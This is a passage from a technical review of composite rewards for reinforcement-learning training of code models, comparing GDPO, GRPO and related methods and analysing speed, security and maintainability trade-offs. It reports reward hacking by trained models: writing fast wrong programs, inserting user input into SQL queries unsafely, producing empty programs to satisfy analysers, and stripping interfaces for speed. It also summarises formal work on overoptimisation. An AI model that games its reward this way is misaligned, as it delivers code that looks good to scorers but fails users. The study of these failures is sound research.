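| CodeContests: too long | 14.2% | 14.3% | 19.3% | 15.8% |
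| CodeContests: errors | 14.1% | 13.2% | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Codeforces: tests passed | 68.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% | 69.4% |
| Codeforces: too long | 18.1% | 18.4% | 16.9% | 13.6% |
| Codeforces: errors | 7.0% | 5.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Taco: tests passed | 45.1% | 48.4% | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Taco: too long | 11.8% | 10.8% | 14.7% | 10.6% |
| Taco: errors | 37.7% | 36.2% | 30.0% | 28.0% |

With two rewards, training with GDPO gave a higher pass rate than GRPO on all four sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points, and about the same share of overlong responses. Adding the bug reward to GDPO reduced both errors and the pass rate on all four sets. The largest drop in errors was 10.7 points, on CodeContests. The pass rate fell, for example, from 71.2% to 69.4% on Codeforces and from 48.4% to 45.1% on Taco. With GRPO, adding the bug reward raised the pass rate on three of the four sets.

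As a result, GDPO's lead in tests passed almost disappears with three rewards, though it still produces fewer errors and fewer overlong responses. The paper describes this as a better balance, which is fair if a developer cares about crashes for their own sake. A user who needs the right answer gains little from a program that prints the wrong one without crashing. Such programs still earn the bug reward, and normalising gives that reward as much weight as the test reward in any group where both vary. A gate on the bug reward might have avoided the loss, but the team did not report trying one. They also report only one result for each setting in this experiment, whereas they averaged five runs in their tool-calling tests, so differences of a point or less may be due to chance.

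### Later comparisons

Other teams have found that GDPO helps most with simple requirements such as an output format. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with rewards for the right call and for the right format. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model with GDPO instead of GRPO raised its average format compliance from 81.0% to 97.1% and its accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%.

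GDPO's advantage over GRPO is less clear with more rewards for code. *CorrGRPO* compared the two algorithms on its seven-part reward, using four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. Averaged over four benchmarks, the share of problems solved at the first attempt differed by at most 0.2 percentage points at the three smaller sizes. At 7 billion parameters, GDPO solved 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%, but GDPO's programs ran faster than the reference solution less often (41.3% of the time, against 44.7% for GRPO).

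CorrGRPO's method had a higher average score than GRPO and GDPO at every model size, reaching 51.5% at 7 billion parameters. It keeps the weighted sum, so the rewards still trade off at the rates the developer chose, and changes only the divisor, which becomes the square root of the summed correlations between the rewards. If none of the correlations is negative, this divisor lies between 1 and 7 for seven rewards, so the method can't magnify a tiny difference as GRPO and GDPO can. This makes it similar to GRPO without division by the standard deviation. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, a model trained with that version of GRPO never learned the format. The format reward may have been too small to matter, since it ranged only from 0 to 1 while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3.

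Even after GDPO's normalisation, some rewards have more pull than others across a whole batch. Zheng and colleagues point out that a reward contributes only in groups where it varies. If an output earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, a group of G outputs includes both successes and failures with probability

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With four outputs per prompt, a check that half of programs pass gives differing scores within 88% of groups. A hard set of tests that 2% pass does so in only 8%, so the easier check supplies about 11 times as much signal, measured by the sum of its squared advantages. DARA multiplies the rarer reward's advantages by the square root of that ratio, up to a cap. In tool calling, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO, but the final results were much the same. *JudgePanel* (2026) instead shifts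 weight during training towards the rewards furthest from their targets, and reports better results than with fixed weights. Both methods give more weight to lagging rewards, which is unwise if a reward lags because its scorer is unreliable.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards in a hidden way. On science questions, GDPO's overall score was 3.5 points higher than that of GRPO on a plain sum for one model, 0.1 higher for another and 0.7 lower for a third. The paper's alternative trains a separate mode of the same model for each reward, plus one that learns what to avoid, and blends the modes' predictions for each token. It beat the best rival method on all three models, by 0.6 to 17.8 points, and a developer can change the blend after training. Each token takes more computation because every mode makes a prediction.

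*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on a few GPUs, reports the most negative results. Verma independently built a similar method and tried four versions on a search agent with five rewards. None beat a single reward gated on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlated rewards and argues that separating them diluted the signal for a correct answer. One version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weaker evidence than they sound. Dilution is still a real risk, because with five equally weighted, uncorrelated rewards, correctness supplies only a fifth of the variance in the combined advantage.

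### Noisy and mistaken scorers

Suppose four archive functions all pass their tests, and a reward model scores their readability at 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. Normalising these scores gives the first function an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same advantages as if only the first had passed the tests. Yet the difference of 0.01 may be only noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a version of this for GRPO, in which the minimum noise in the normalised update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt.

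GRPO has this problem only when the total barely varies. GDPO has it whenever any component barely varies, even if the outputs differ widely on the others. A yes-or-no reward that nearly every output earns is also risky. If a static analyser wrongly flags one program out of 16, that program's security advantage is −3.9, a much larger penalty than it could get for failing tests that half the group passed.

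Dropping the standard deviation removes the amplification. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement after dropping it, using rewards with many possible values. The tool-calling failure suggests that developers who drop it need to put their rewards on sensible scales first. As a compromise, Ichihara and colleagues estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept them fixed. This prevented reward hacking almost as well as normalising within each group, so most of the benefit of normalising seems to come from a reasonable scale. For code, a developer could measure how much each score varies over a large sample of programs and divide the score by that amount. The exchange rate between scores would then stay the same for every prompt, though the estimates could go out of date as the policy changes.

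Rescaling the rewards does not identify which scorer is wrong. In Ichihara and colleagues' experiments on translation into Chinese, the readability scorer gave high scores to text in other languages. With GRPO, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% when the team normalised each reward. Adding a large penalty for other languages to the scorer lowered GRPO's figure to 1.2%. Either remedy alone gave translations of about the same quality, as judged by the separate language model. But normalising helped here because the readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. If they had varied less, normalising would have increased the faulty scorer's influence.

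## Trade-offs between correctness, speed, security and maintainability

When training on a composite reward improves one quality of code, another often gets worse. Sometimes the conflict is inherent. An archive function that checks every file name before writing takes slightly longer than one that doesn't, and no training method can remove that extra time. Fast algorithms are also often harder to get right than slow ones, so a model that attempts more of them will make more mistakes unless it becomes more capable. In other cases, the developer has created the conflict. If the timings are mostly noise, or if the reward favours wrong programs that finish quickly, correctness can fall even though the model could have learned to write programs that are both correct and fast.

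A developer can fix an apparent trade-off caused by a bad timer or a bad reward, but a real conflict between qualities forces a choice about how much of one to give up. The best way to tell them apart is to improve the measurements and the reward while keeping the model and the training budget the same. If the loss in quality disappears, the qualities did not have to conflict, at least for that model and those tasks.

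### Measuring running time accurately

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a team at Meta made this comparison for correctness and speed, training models to solve programming-contest problems in Python. The tests that come with these problems take 0.088 seconds on average, so a random delay of a few hundredths of a second can decide which of two programs looks faster.

To get longer running times, the team had a language model write programs that generate larger inputs, and kept a generated test only when human solutions agreed on the output. The new speed tests average 0.334 seconds, and 6.9% of them take more than a second, compared with 0.4% of the original tests. The team then trained only on problems where running time varied enough from test to test, meaning that the middle half of the times spanned at least 30% of the median. Fewer than 4% of problems qualified with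 the original tests, compared with 48% with the larger ones.

The choice of machine matters just as much. Developers often run generated programs on the same machines that carry out the training, where other work can slow them down. When the team repeatedly timed unchanged programs on such machines and ranked them against human solutions, a program's best and worst positions were 41 percentile points apart on average, enough for the same code to look fast in one run and slow in the next. The team tried four formulas for predicting reliable timings from these measurements, but all four were less accurate than a simple average.

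They therefore moved the timing to a separate group of machines that run each program in isolation, where a program's score varied by only about 3 points between repeated measurements. These machines still sped up and slowed down over time, so the team adjusted the stored human timings to match the machines' current speed. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

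### Paying for speed without losing correctness

The paper's main measure counts a program only if it is correct and its running time ranks high enough among human solutions to the same problem. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 after 10,000 training steps, on 302 problems not used in training. The "correct" column has no speed requirement.

| Training reward | Correct | Correct and in the faster half | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
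|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Shorter running time, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

The simple running-time reward already had a gate, since it rewarded only correct programs and gave faster ones more. Even so, the model solved 43.1% of problems, compared with 46.9% after correctness training on the same improved tests. The team's repeated runs suggest that chance could explain a gap of about two points between single runs, so this 3.8-point loss is probably real. The share of programs that were both correct and in the faster half rose by 1.1 points.

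The reward in the last row uses ranks instead of seconds. It ranks the program's running time on each test against the running times of human-written programs, then averages the ranks over all the tests. A program earns 1 if it is correct and its average rank is in the fastest 30%, and −1 otherwise. With this reward, 31.3% of programs were correct and in the faster half, compared with 20.6% after correctness training on the same tests. Overall correctness stayed about the same, while the share of correct programs in the faster half rose from 44% to 68%.

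So the code could have become faster without the drop in correctness seen under the simple reward. A rank probably works better because it means about the same thing on every problem, whereas a runtime of two seconds may be excellent on one problem and poor on another.

The ranking reward still needs suitable tests. When the team used it on problems where running time barely varied between tests, only 9.1% of programs were correct and in the fastest 30% after 5,000 steps, compared with 16.1% on suitable problems. Ordinary correctness training on the same unsuitable problems reached 8.3%, so ranking added almost no benefit there.

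Even when the timings are reliable, a badly chosen speed requirement can also create a conflict between speed and correctness. In one set of runs, the team based a separate time limit for each test on the running times of human-written programs. After 5,000 steps, these models solved between 31.0% and 35.5% of problems, while models trained with two of the better rewards solved 40.9% and 42.9% by then. So many groups of programs earned identical rewards that training became very slow, and the team stopped these runs early.

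### Blends, gates and a single pass mark

The team also compared several ways of combining correctness with the same ranking information. The "collapsed" reward is the single pass mark described above, which scores a slow correct program the same as a wrong one. The "two-gate" reward gives wrong programs −1 and gives correct programs a higher reward if they are also fast. The additive blend rewards correctness and speed separately, so a fast wrong program can still get some reward. Multitask training treats correctness and speed as separate tasks within one run. CWM, in the last two columns, is a 32-billion-parameter code model from Meta.

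| Form of reward | Qwen 7B: correct | Qwen 7B: correct, faster half | CWM 32B: correct | CWM 32B: correct, faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | 46.2% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 50.4% |
| Two-gate, yes-or-no speed | 47.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Two-gate, continuous speed | 47.6% | 24.3% | not run | not run |
| Additive blend, yes-or-no speed | 35.8% | 25.4% | 68.3% | 49.9% |
| Multitask, yes-or-no speed | 30.3% | 21.8% | not run | not run |
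| Speed only | 0% | 0% | not run | not run |

On the smaller model, the blend lowered correctness by about ten points compared with the collapsed reward and also produced fewer fast correct programs. Because both results were worse, the loss came from the reward rather than from a conflict between correctness and speed. Rewarding speed alone left the model unable to solve anything.

The collapsed and two-gate rewards are too close on Qwen 7B to say which is better. The collapsed reward gives the policy no credit for a correct program that is too slow, but this removed little of the training signal. With ordinary correctness training, the team had to skip 25% of batches because every program for a prompt earned the same reward. The improved tests added 3 percentage points to that figure, and the speed requirement added another 4.

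A continuous speed score gave the policy more detailed feedback but produced slower programs than a threshold did. The team suspects that a threshold filters out some timing noise. The size of the reward may matter too. A program that moves from the 40th percentile to the 20th gains only 0.2 on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, but it gains the full reward if it crosses a threshold at the 30th. When the team rescaled the speed score to run from 0.5 to 1, the share of all programs that were both correct and in the faster half fell again, to 21.4%, and correctness did not improve.

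The blend lowered CWM's correctness far less, by about two points. CWM solves around 70% of the problems, so it probably writes fewer fast wrong programs for the blend to reward. A strong starting model can therefore hide a weakness in the reward, and a developer who tested the blend only on CWM might conclude that gates are unnecessary.

The results for a third model are less favourable to the collapsed reward. After the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 was trained for correctness on the improved tests, 60.0% of its programs were correct, and 28.7% were both correct and in the faster half. The collapsed reward raised the share that were both correct and fast to 39.6% but lowered overall correctness to 55.7%. The paper reports this as a slight gain in correctness because its main comparison is with training on the original tests, which reached 54.8%. A two-gate reward with a stepped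 speed score kept correctness at 59.3% and put 37.6% of programs in the faster half. For this model, the two-gate reward looks like the better choice unless the extra speed is worth losing several points of correctness.

### An additive reward for improving existing programs

Du, Luu and colleagues (2025), in *Afterburner*, used an additive reward for a different task. Their model receives a problem, an existing program and a measurement of its performance, and tries to write a more efficient version. It can repeat this over several rounds, with the best program so far as the next starting point. The team trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 with GRPO and the reward

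R = β_f R_format + β_c R_correct + β_e R_efficiency

The format term is 1 or −1. The correctness term depends on both programs. It is 1 for repairing a program that failed its tests, 0.5 for keeping a working program correct, −0.5 for leaving a broken program broken, and −1 for breaking a working one. If the running time changes from E_in to E_out, the efficiency term is

R_efficiency = tanh((E_in − E_out) / E_in)

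The tanh function keeps the score between −1 and 1. Halving the running time gives a score of 0.46, and doubling it gives −0.76. The same formula can score memory use instead.

The efficiency term in the sum does not depend on correctness. Suppose the original program fails its tests after running for one second, and the correctness and efficiency weights are equal. A correct replacement that takes five seconds gets 1 for correctness and almost −1 for efficiency, a total of about 0. A wrong replacement that returns immediately gets −0.5 for correctness and 0.76 for efficiency, a total of 0.26. The wrong replacement therefore gets the higher reward if the sandbox records the actual running times of failed programs.

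Correctness and speed improved together. After eight rounds, 38.3% of the model's programs failed their tests, compared with 72.0% for the original Qwen model. The share of programs faster than every human solution in the collection rose from 0.67% to 8.00%, but the share slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%. Among programs that passed the tests, that slower share rose from about 1% to 12%.

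Du and colleagues describe the slow programs as a drawback of exploring more unusual solutions. The reward may also have contributed, because the tanh function flattens out. A program five times slower than the original gets almost exactly the same penalty as one fifty times slower, so the reward does little to discourage extreme slowdowns. The experiment has no gated version for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the problem came from adding the rewards together. The original Qwen model also didn't go through the same eight rounds of improvement.

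### Where correctness and speed really conflict

Better rewards remove some trade-offs between correctness and speed, but others remain. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, studied this with rewards that contain no separate speed score. Each policy earned 1 for passing every test shorter than a set length and 0 otherwise:

Rₖ = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise.

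The team trained a separate policy for each k from 2 to 6, and another on all the tests. A slow program can pass the short tests but not the long ones, which require an efficient algorithm. Any program that passes all the tests also passes the short ones, so one might expect the reward that uses all the tests to produce the best policy overall.

On hard problems, policies trained with stricter rewards ran out of time or memory less often but gave more wrong answers, so the share of problems they solved barely changed. Zheng and colleagues call this trade-off curve a correctness–efficiency frontier. It appeared whether the model wrote its answer directly, tested code with Python tools or worked in a terminal.

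Where the frontier appears depends on the model's ability. On LiveCodeBench, it appeared only on hard problems for a 32-billion-parameter model, but already on medium ones for a 7-billion-parameter model. On easier problems, a model can often find an algorithm that is both correct and fast. Near the limit of its ability, it more often has to choose between a slow method it can write correctly and a fast one it may get wrong.

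Poor labels could have produced a similar pattern, because a program that runs out of time may also contain an undetected bug. To check, the team gave these programs 100 times as long to run, and between 16% and 40% of them then passed every test. For programs that were still too slow, a language model judged whether the code was correct, and people reviewed the cases where its repeated verdicts disagreed. The team reclassified 5% to 32% of the original time and memory failures as wrong programs, but the trade-off remained.

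Two of the team's examples show how the policies differ. In one, the task is to find where falling bars will come to rest on a grid. The policy trained on short tests and the policy trained on all tests both began with a quick single-pass method that gave wrong answers. The short-test policy switched to simulating the movement step by step and solved the problem in all five attempts. The all-test policy kept adjusting the quick method and failed all five.

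The other problem is to find the largest palindrome that has a given number of digits, up to 100,000, and is divisible by a given number. Both policies started by counting down through the palindromes and found that this took too long. The policy trained on short tests submitted the slow program anyway. The other policy developed a method that tracks remainders and took about half a second on the largest inputs, although only one of its five attempts succeeded.

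Partial credit did not remove the trade-off. The team tried a reward that pays one sixth for each length limit a program satisfies, which is the average of the six yes-or-no rewards:

R = (R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅ + R₆ + R_all) / 6

The resulting policies landed on the same frontier. A simplified calculation suggests why. In the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the reward appears inside an exponential. If the reward R is an average of six rewards, the exponential becomes a product, so the best policy for R is a geometric mean of the best policies for the six rewards, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Partial credit therefore recombines the same test results without adding information about the model's mistakes. The team trained without a KL penalty, so they offer this calculation only as intuition.

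Giving the policy more information worked slightly better. After a failed attempt, the team showed the policy its program and statistics on how the tests had failed, and trained it to write a better one. In a control run, the policy got extra attempts without that information. For the 32-billion-parameter model without tools, both methods reduced time and memory failures, but only training with the extra information also reduced wrong answers. The model trained this way solved 62.6% of all problems at the first attempt, compared with 61.2% for the control. On hard problems the two scored almost the same, at 30.9% and 30.8%, and the gains in other settings were smaller and less consistent.

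Developers can also adjust the balance between correctness and speed after training, with little extra computation. Zheng and colleagues did this by adding the parameter difference between a strictly trained policy and a loosely trained one to the strict policy. On 141 medium and hard problems that both the strict and adjusted policies solved, the adjusted policy's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average. Stronger adjustments led to more wrong answers, so the method does not remove the trade-off.

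No single point on the frontier is best for every problem. Of the hard problems, 24.4% had a solution at every adjustment setting, 47.2% only at some, and 28.5% at none. A developer who can make many attempts may therefore do better by sampling from several policies than by looking for one perfect balance.

### Why some speed gains cost nothing

The ranking reward made programs faster with little or no loss of correctness on two of Meta's three models, while stricter tests moved Zheng and colleagues' policies along a trade-off between correctness and speed. Much of this difference is probably due to the kind of improvement each reward requires. A program often needs a better algorithm to pass the longest tests within a time limit, but it may only need to read its input faster to rise in a ranking.

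*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* used a language model to compare CWM's fastest solutions after ranking-based training with those from ordinary correctness training. Among the pairs it could classify, the ranking-trained model won 47% through faster input and output, 34% through small savings such as avoiding temporary data, and only 13% through a program whose running time grew more slowly with input size. A model can often make the first two kinds of change without altering the algorithm, so they carry less risk of a wrong answer.

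These proportions are rough. The language model identified the faster program in only 68% of its attempts, and the team left out the pairs it couldn't classify. Changes to input handling are easier to spot than changes to an algorithm, so the figures may understate the algorithmic gains.

Other results in the same paper look more like a real conflict between speed and correctness. On LiveCodeBench, which the team had not trained on, CWM's typical correct program was faster with the ranking reward than with ordinary training on 83% of the problems compared. But the share of problems solved fell from 56.4% to 53.9% overall, and from 29.8% to 25.8% on hard problems.

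The speed reward does not account for all of this loss. Correctness training on the improved tests had already lowered the score on hard problems to 26.9%, and adding the ranking reward lowered it by only about one more point. The evaluation also had no time limit, so slow solutions that might otherwise have timed out could still pass. Within ten attempts, the ranking-trained model solved 65.6% of all problems, close to the 66.3% after ordinary training. It could still solve almost as many problems, but less reliably.

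### Security, maintainability and correctness

For security and maintainability, the most direct test of a composite reward comes from Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. Their method, REAL, combines unit tests with a static analyser:

R = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function

The function score is the share of tests passed. The quality score is 1 if the analyser finds no problems and 0 otherwise. Code that does not run gets −1 instead of the sum. The team says it averages the two scores, which corresponds to α = 0.5.

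For security, the analyser traces whether untrusted input can reach a dangerous operation without a safety check. For example, it warns if a program inserts a user's text directly into a database query, which could let an attacker change the query. For maintainability, the team used MyPy, a Python tool that reports missing type annotations and mismatched types.

The team used PPO to train the 0.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 types of security weakness and has 164 test tasks, SafeSQL has 85 tasks about database queries, and APPS+ has 519 algorithmic problems scored for maintainability. The table shows the 7B model before training, after training on each reward alone, and after training on both.

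| Benchmark and measure | Before training | Tests only | Analyser only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+: passes all tests | 29.9% | 78.0% | 34.1% | 75.6% |
| SecCodePLT+: no security warning | 39.0% | 34.8% | 83.5% | 82.9% |
| SecCodePLT+: meets both standards | 11.0% | 28.7% | 28.7% | 61.6% |
| SafeSQL: passes all tests | 64.7% | 87.1% | 63.5% | 85.9% |
| SafeSQL: no security warning | 88.2% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
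| SafeSQL: meets both standards | 58.8% | 3.5% | 63.5% | 85.9% |
| APPS+: passes all tests | 59.0% | 66.7% | 56.5% | 66.7% |
| APPS+: no type-checker warning | 15.8% | 15.0% | 94.4% | 92.3% |
| APPS+: meets both standards | 10.8% | 12.1% | 54.1% | 62.0% |

On SafeSQL, rewarding only test results cut the share of programs without a security warning from 88.2% to 5.9%. The share also ended below 9% at the other two model sizes. A plausible reason is that pasting input straight into a query is an easy way to get the right answer, and the tests do not penalise it.

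The combined reward shows that that fall does not reflect a conflict between correctness and security. It brought security to 100% and lowered correctness by only 1.2 points, or one task out of 85. Correctness fell by four tasks out of 164 on SecCodePLT+ and did not fall on APPS+. The share of programs that were both correct and secure is also about what one would expect if the two were unrelated. On SecCodePLT+, multiplying 75.6% by 82.9% gives 62.7%, close to the actual 61.6%. If secure programs were much more likely to be wrong, the actual figure would be clearly lower.

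Small models had more trouble combining the two. On SecCodePLT+, the 0.5B model passed the tests on 73.2% of tasks when it was rewarded only for passing tests, and on 58.5% when it was trained with the combined reward. This fits the finding that trade-offs appear near the limit of a model's ability, but the pattern did not hold on APPS+, where the combined reward raised the same model's correctness from 25.1% to 30.6%.

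The opposite mistake, rewarding only quality, produced the empty programs and bare comments described earlier. Yao and colleagues saw them in early experiments on the PurpleLLaMA security dataset, and their later results show traces of the same problem. With the analyser as its only reward, the 0.5B model had no type-checker warnings on 99.8% of the APPS+ tasks but passed the tests on only 4.4%. The 7B model lost only 2.5 points of correctness, so a quality-only reward does not always destroy a model's ability to solve the task.

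REAL is a weighted sum, like the blend that did badly for speed, so a useless program can still get the quality share of the reward. The sum probably worked here because a secure query is usually no harder to write than an insecure one, so the policy could reach the full score of 1. The quality score also levelled off before the test score in the team's SafeSQL example. Once nearly every program passes the analyser, the remaining differences in reward come from the tests. Speed has no such end point, because a program can nearly always be made a little faster.

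Supervised training on safe reference solutions brought the 7B model to 86.6% correct on SecCodePLT+, about 11 points above REAL, but only 51.2% of the supervised model's programs were free of security warnings. REAL's quality scores come from the same analysers that supplied its reward, so they show only that the policy learned to pass those tools' checks.

### Which qualities have been compared

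Together, these studies measure correctness alongside speed, security and one aspect of maintainability, but they provide much less evidence about how the other qualities affect one another. Du and colleagues measured running time and memory use on the same programs, but Yao and colleagues scored security and maintainability on separate benchmarks and did not measure speed. Neither of the Meta studies scored security or maintainability.

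Speed and maintainability may well conflict. In the ranking experiments, models learned to remove class wrappers and other structure that slowed their programs slightly, even though a test harness or another program might need it. The team therefore had to evaluate the models on LiveCodeBench through plain input and output instead of function calls. They attribute the behaviour to both the speed reward and the lack of instruction-following examples in earlier training, and suggest adding a requirement to preserve interfaces. They did not score maintainability, so the size of the loss is unknown.

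Speed and security could conflict in a similar way, because a safety check takes time and ordinary inputs never need it. If a developer rewarded archive functions only for speed and correctness, a function that skipped the check on file names would rank slightly higher. A security gate would prevent that, but none of these studies added one to a speed reward.

Security and maintainability may sometimes support each other. In one example from Yao and colleagues, the policy learned to convert a user's text into a number before using it in a query, which makes the code safer and its types clearer. But MyPy covers only a small part of maintainability. Adding a type annotation rarely forces a programmer to change an algorithm, whereas making code easier to understand sometimes does. The music programs in the previous section became less faithful to the original notes as they became more readable,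 so the small sacrifice needed to satisfy a type checker is a poor guide to the sacrifice needed to make code readable.

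## Why a composite is still an imperfect measure

A composite reward can cover correctness, speed, security and maintainability and still measure code quality poorly. Each component only estimates the quality it is meant to measure, and developers also care about things that no component scores. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards as compressed versions of what people want. Many different outputs get the same score, and training tends to favour the ones that are easiest to produce. The paper counts unit tests among these rewards, because a test rewards the right result however the model arrived at it.

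### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the standard demonstration of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers using its scores, then trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those pairs. They optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or PPO, and tracked both scores. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

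Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting version, and the starting version's gold score is set to zero. The constant α mostly controls how fast quality rises at first, and β controls how soon the proxy's mistakes outweigh the gains. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β doubles both the distance to the peak and its height. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

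Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β, so the policy could move further from its starting point before quality fell. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Like stopping early, the KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but did not improve quality at any given distance. The team warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

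Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary programs that explanatory comments go with readable code. That rule is reasonable for ordinary programs but fails when a policy starts to comment every line. Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus unrelated, normally distributed noise, choosing outputs with higher scores always raises the average quality, though by less than the scores suggest.

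In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation. They collected chat responses throughout training and checked whether each contained any token that would have been implausible in the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons for responses without such tokens, but on only 58.1% for responses with them. Responses with such tokens became more common as training went on.

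Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

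Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of outputs is normally distributed:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all possible outputs relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the data term, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimisation.

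The limit from data rises very slowly. With p set to 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises it by only about 24%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality for the smallest proxies. Log M alone explained 99.0%, so the experiments support slow growth more clearly than they support this particular formula. The team tested best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning but did not train a policy. Even so, developers should probably not rely on collecting more pairs of the same kind to improve a weak readability scorer.

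### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy could lead training in the wrong direction at all. They call a proxy hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected reward. In plain terms, switching from π to π′ raises the score but makes the results worse.

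Suppose every archive function works, and a developer cares equally about whether it is fast, readable and secure. A reward for speed alone is hackable, because it ranks a fast function that is unreadable and insecure above a slower one that is readable and secure. Rewarding both speed and readability looks safer, because it never reverses the developer's ranking of two individual functions, although it may score them equally when the developer prefers one.

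However, a language model writes different programs with different probabilities, and its expected reward is an average over them. Suppose one policy's functions are fast 60% of the time, readable 60% of the time and never secure, while a second policy's are fast 50% of the time, readable 50% of the time and always secure. The proxy, which omits security, gives the first policy 1.2 and the second 1.0, but their true values are 1.2 and 2.0. The proxy is therefore hackable when used to compare policies, even though it was safe for individual functions.

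Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly unavoidable. When a policy can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The simplest version of the proof assumes that both rewards vary but never rank two policies in opposite orders. Mixing the best policy with the worst in different proportions produces every score in between, so any other policy has the same true reward as some mixture and the same proxy reward as some mixture. If those two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, which contradicts the assumption. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so the rewards rank all policies identically.

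Even if a composite scores every quality perfectly, slightly wrong weights can make it favour the wrong policy. Suppose users value speed and security equally, but the composite gives speed a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4. A policy with average scores of 0.80 for speed and 0.50 for security gets a composite reward of 0.68, while a policy with 0.60 for speed and 0.72 for security gets 0.65. With equal weights, the second policy would score 0.66 and the first 0.65, so users would slightly prefer the second.

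As this example suggests, the definition is very strict. A loss of 0.01 counts as much as a disaster, and reversals count even if training never reaches them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues for a narrower definition of hacking. It applies only to reasonable proxies, meaning those that correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's outputs. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states the condition under which such a proxy is hackable: the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. By this standard, training can go well past the point where true reward peaks before it counts as hacking. On Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, overoptimisation begins at the peak, but quality doesn't fall below its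 starting level until d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is four times its value there.

### Averaging several estimates of one quality

Developers can average several scorers that estimate the same quality, which can cancel some of their errors. When they instead add scores for different qualities, the composite covers more of what matters, but each scorer's errors remain.

To see how much averaging can help, suppose that readability varies between programs with a variance of 1 and that a scorer adds an unrelated error, also with a variance of 1. If both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues' formula gives the share of a score advantage that is real:

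real share = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With one scorer, half the variance in scores comes from real differences in readability, so a program that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point more readable. Averaging n scorers multiplies the error variance by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, where ρ is the correlation between any two scorers' errors.

| Scorers of the same quality | Error variance | Real share of an advantage |
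|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 50% |
| Four with independent errors | 0.25 | 80% |
| Four with an error correlation of 0.8 | 0.85 | 54% |
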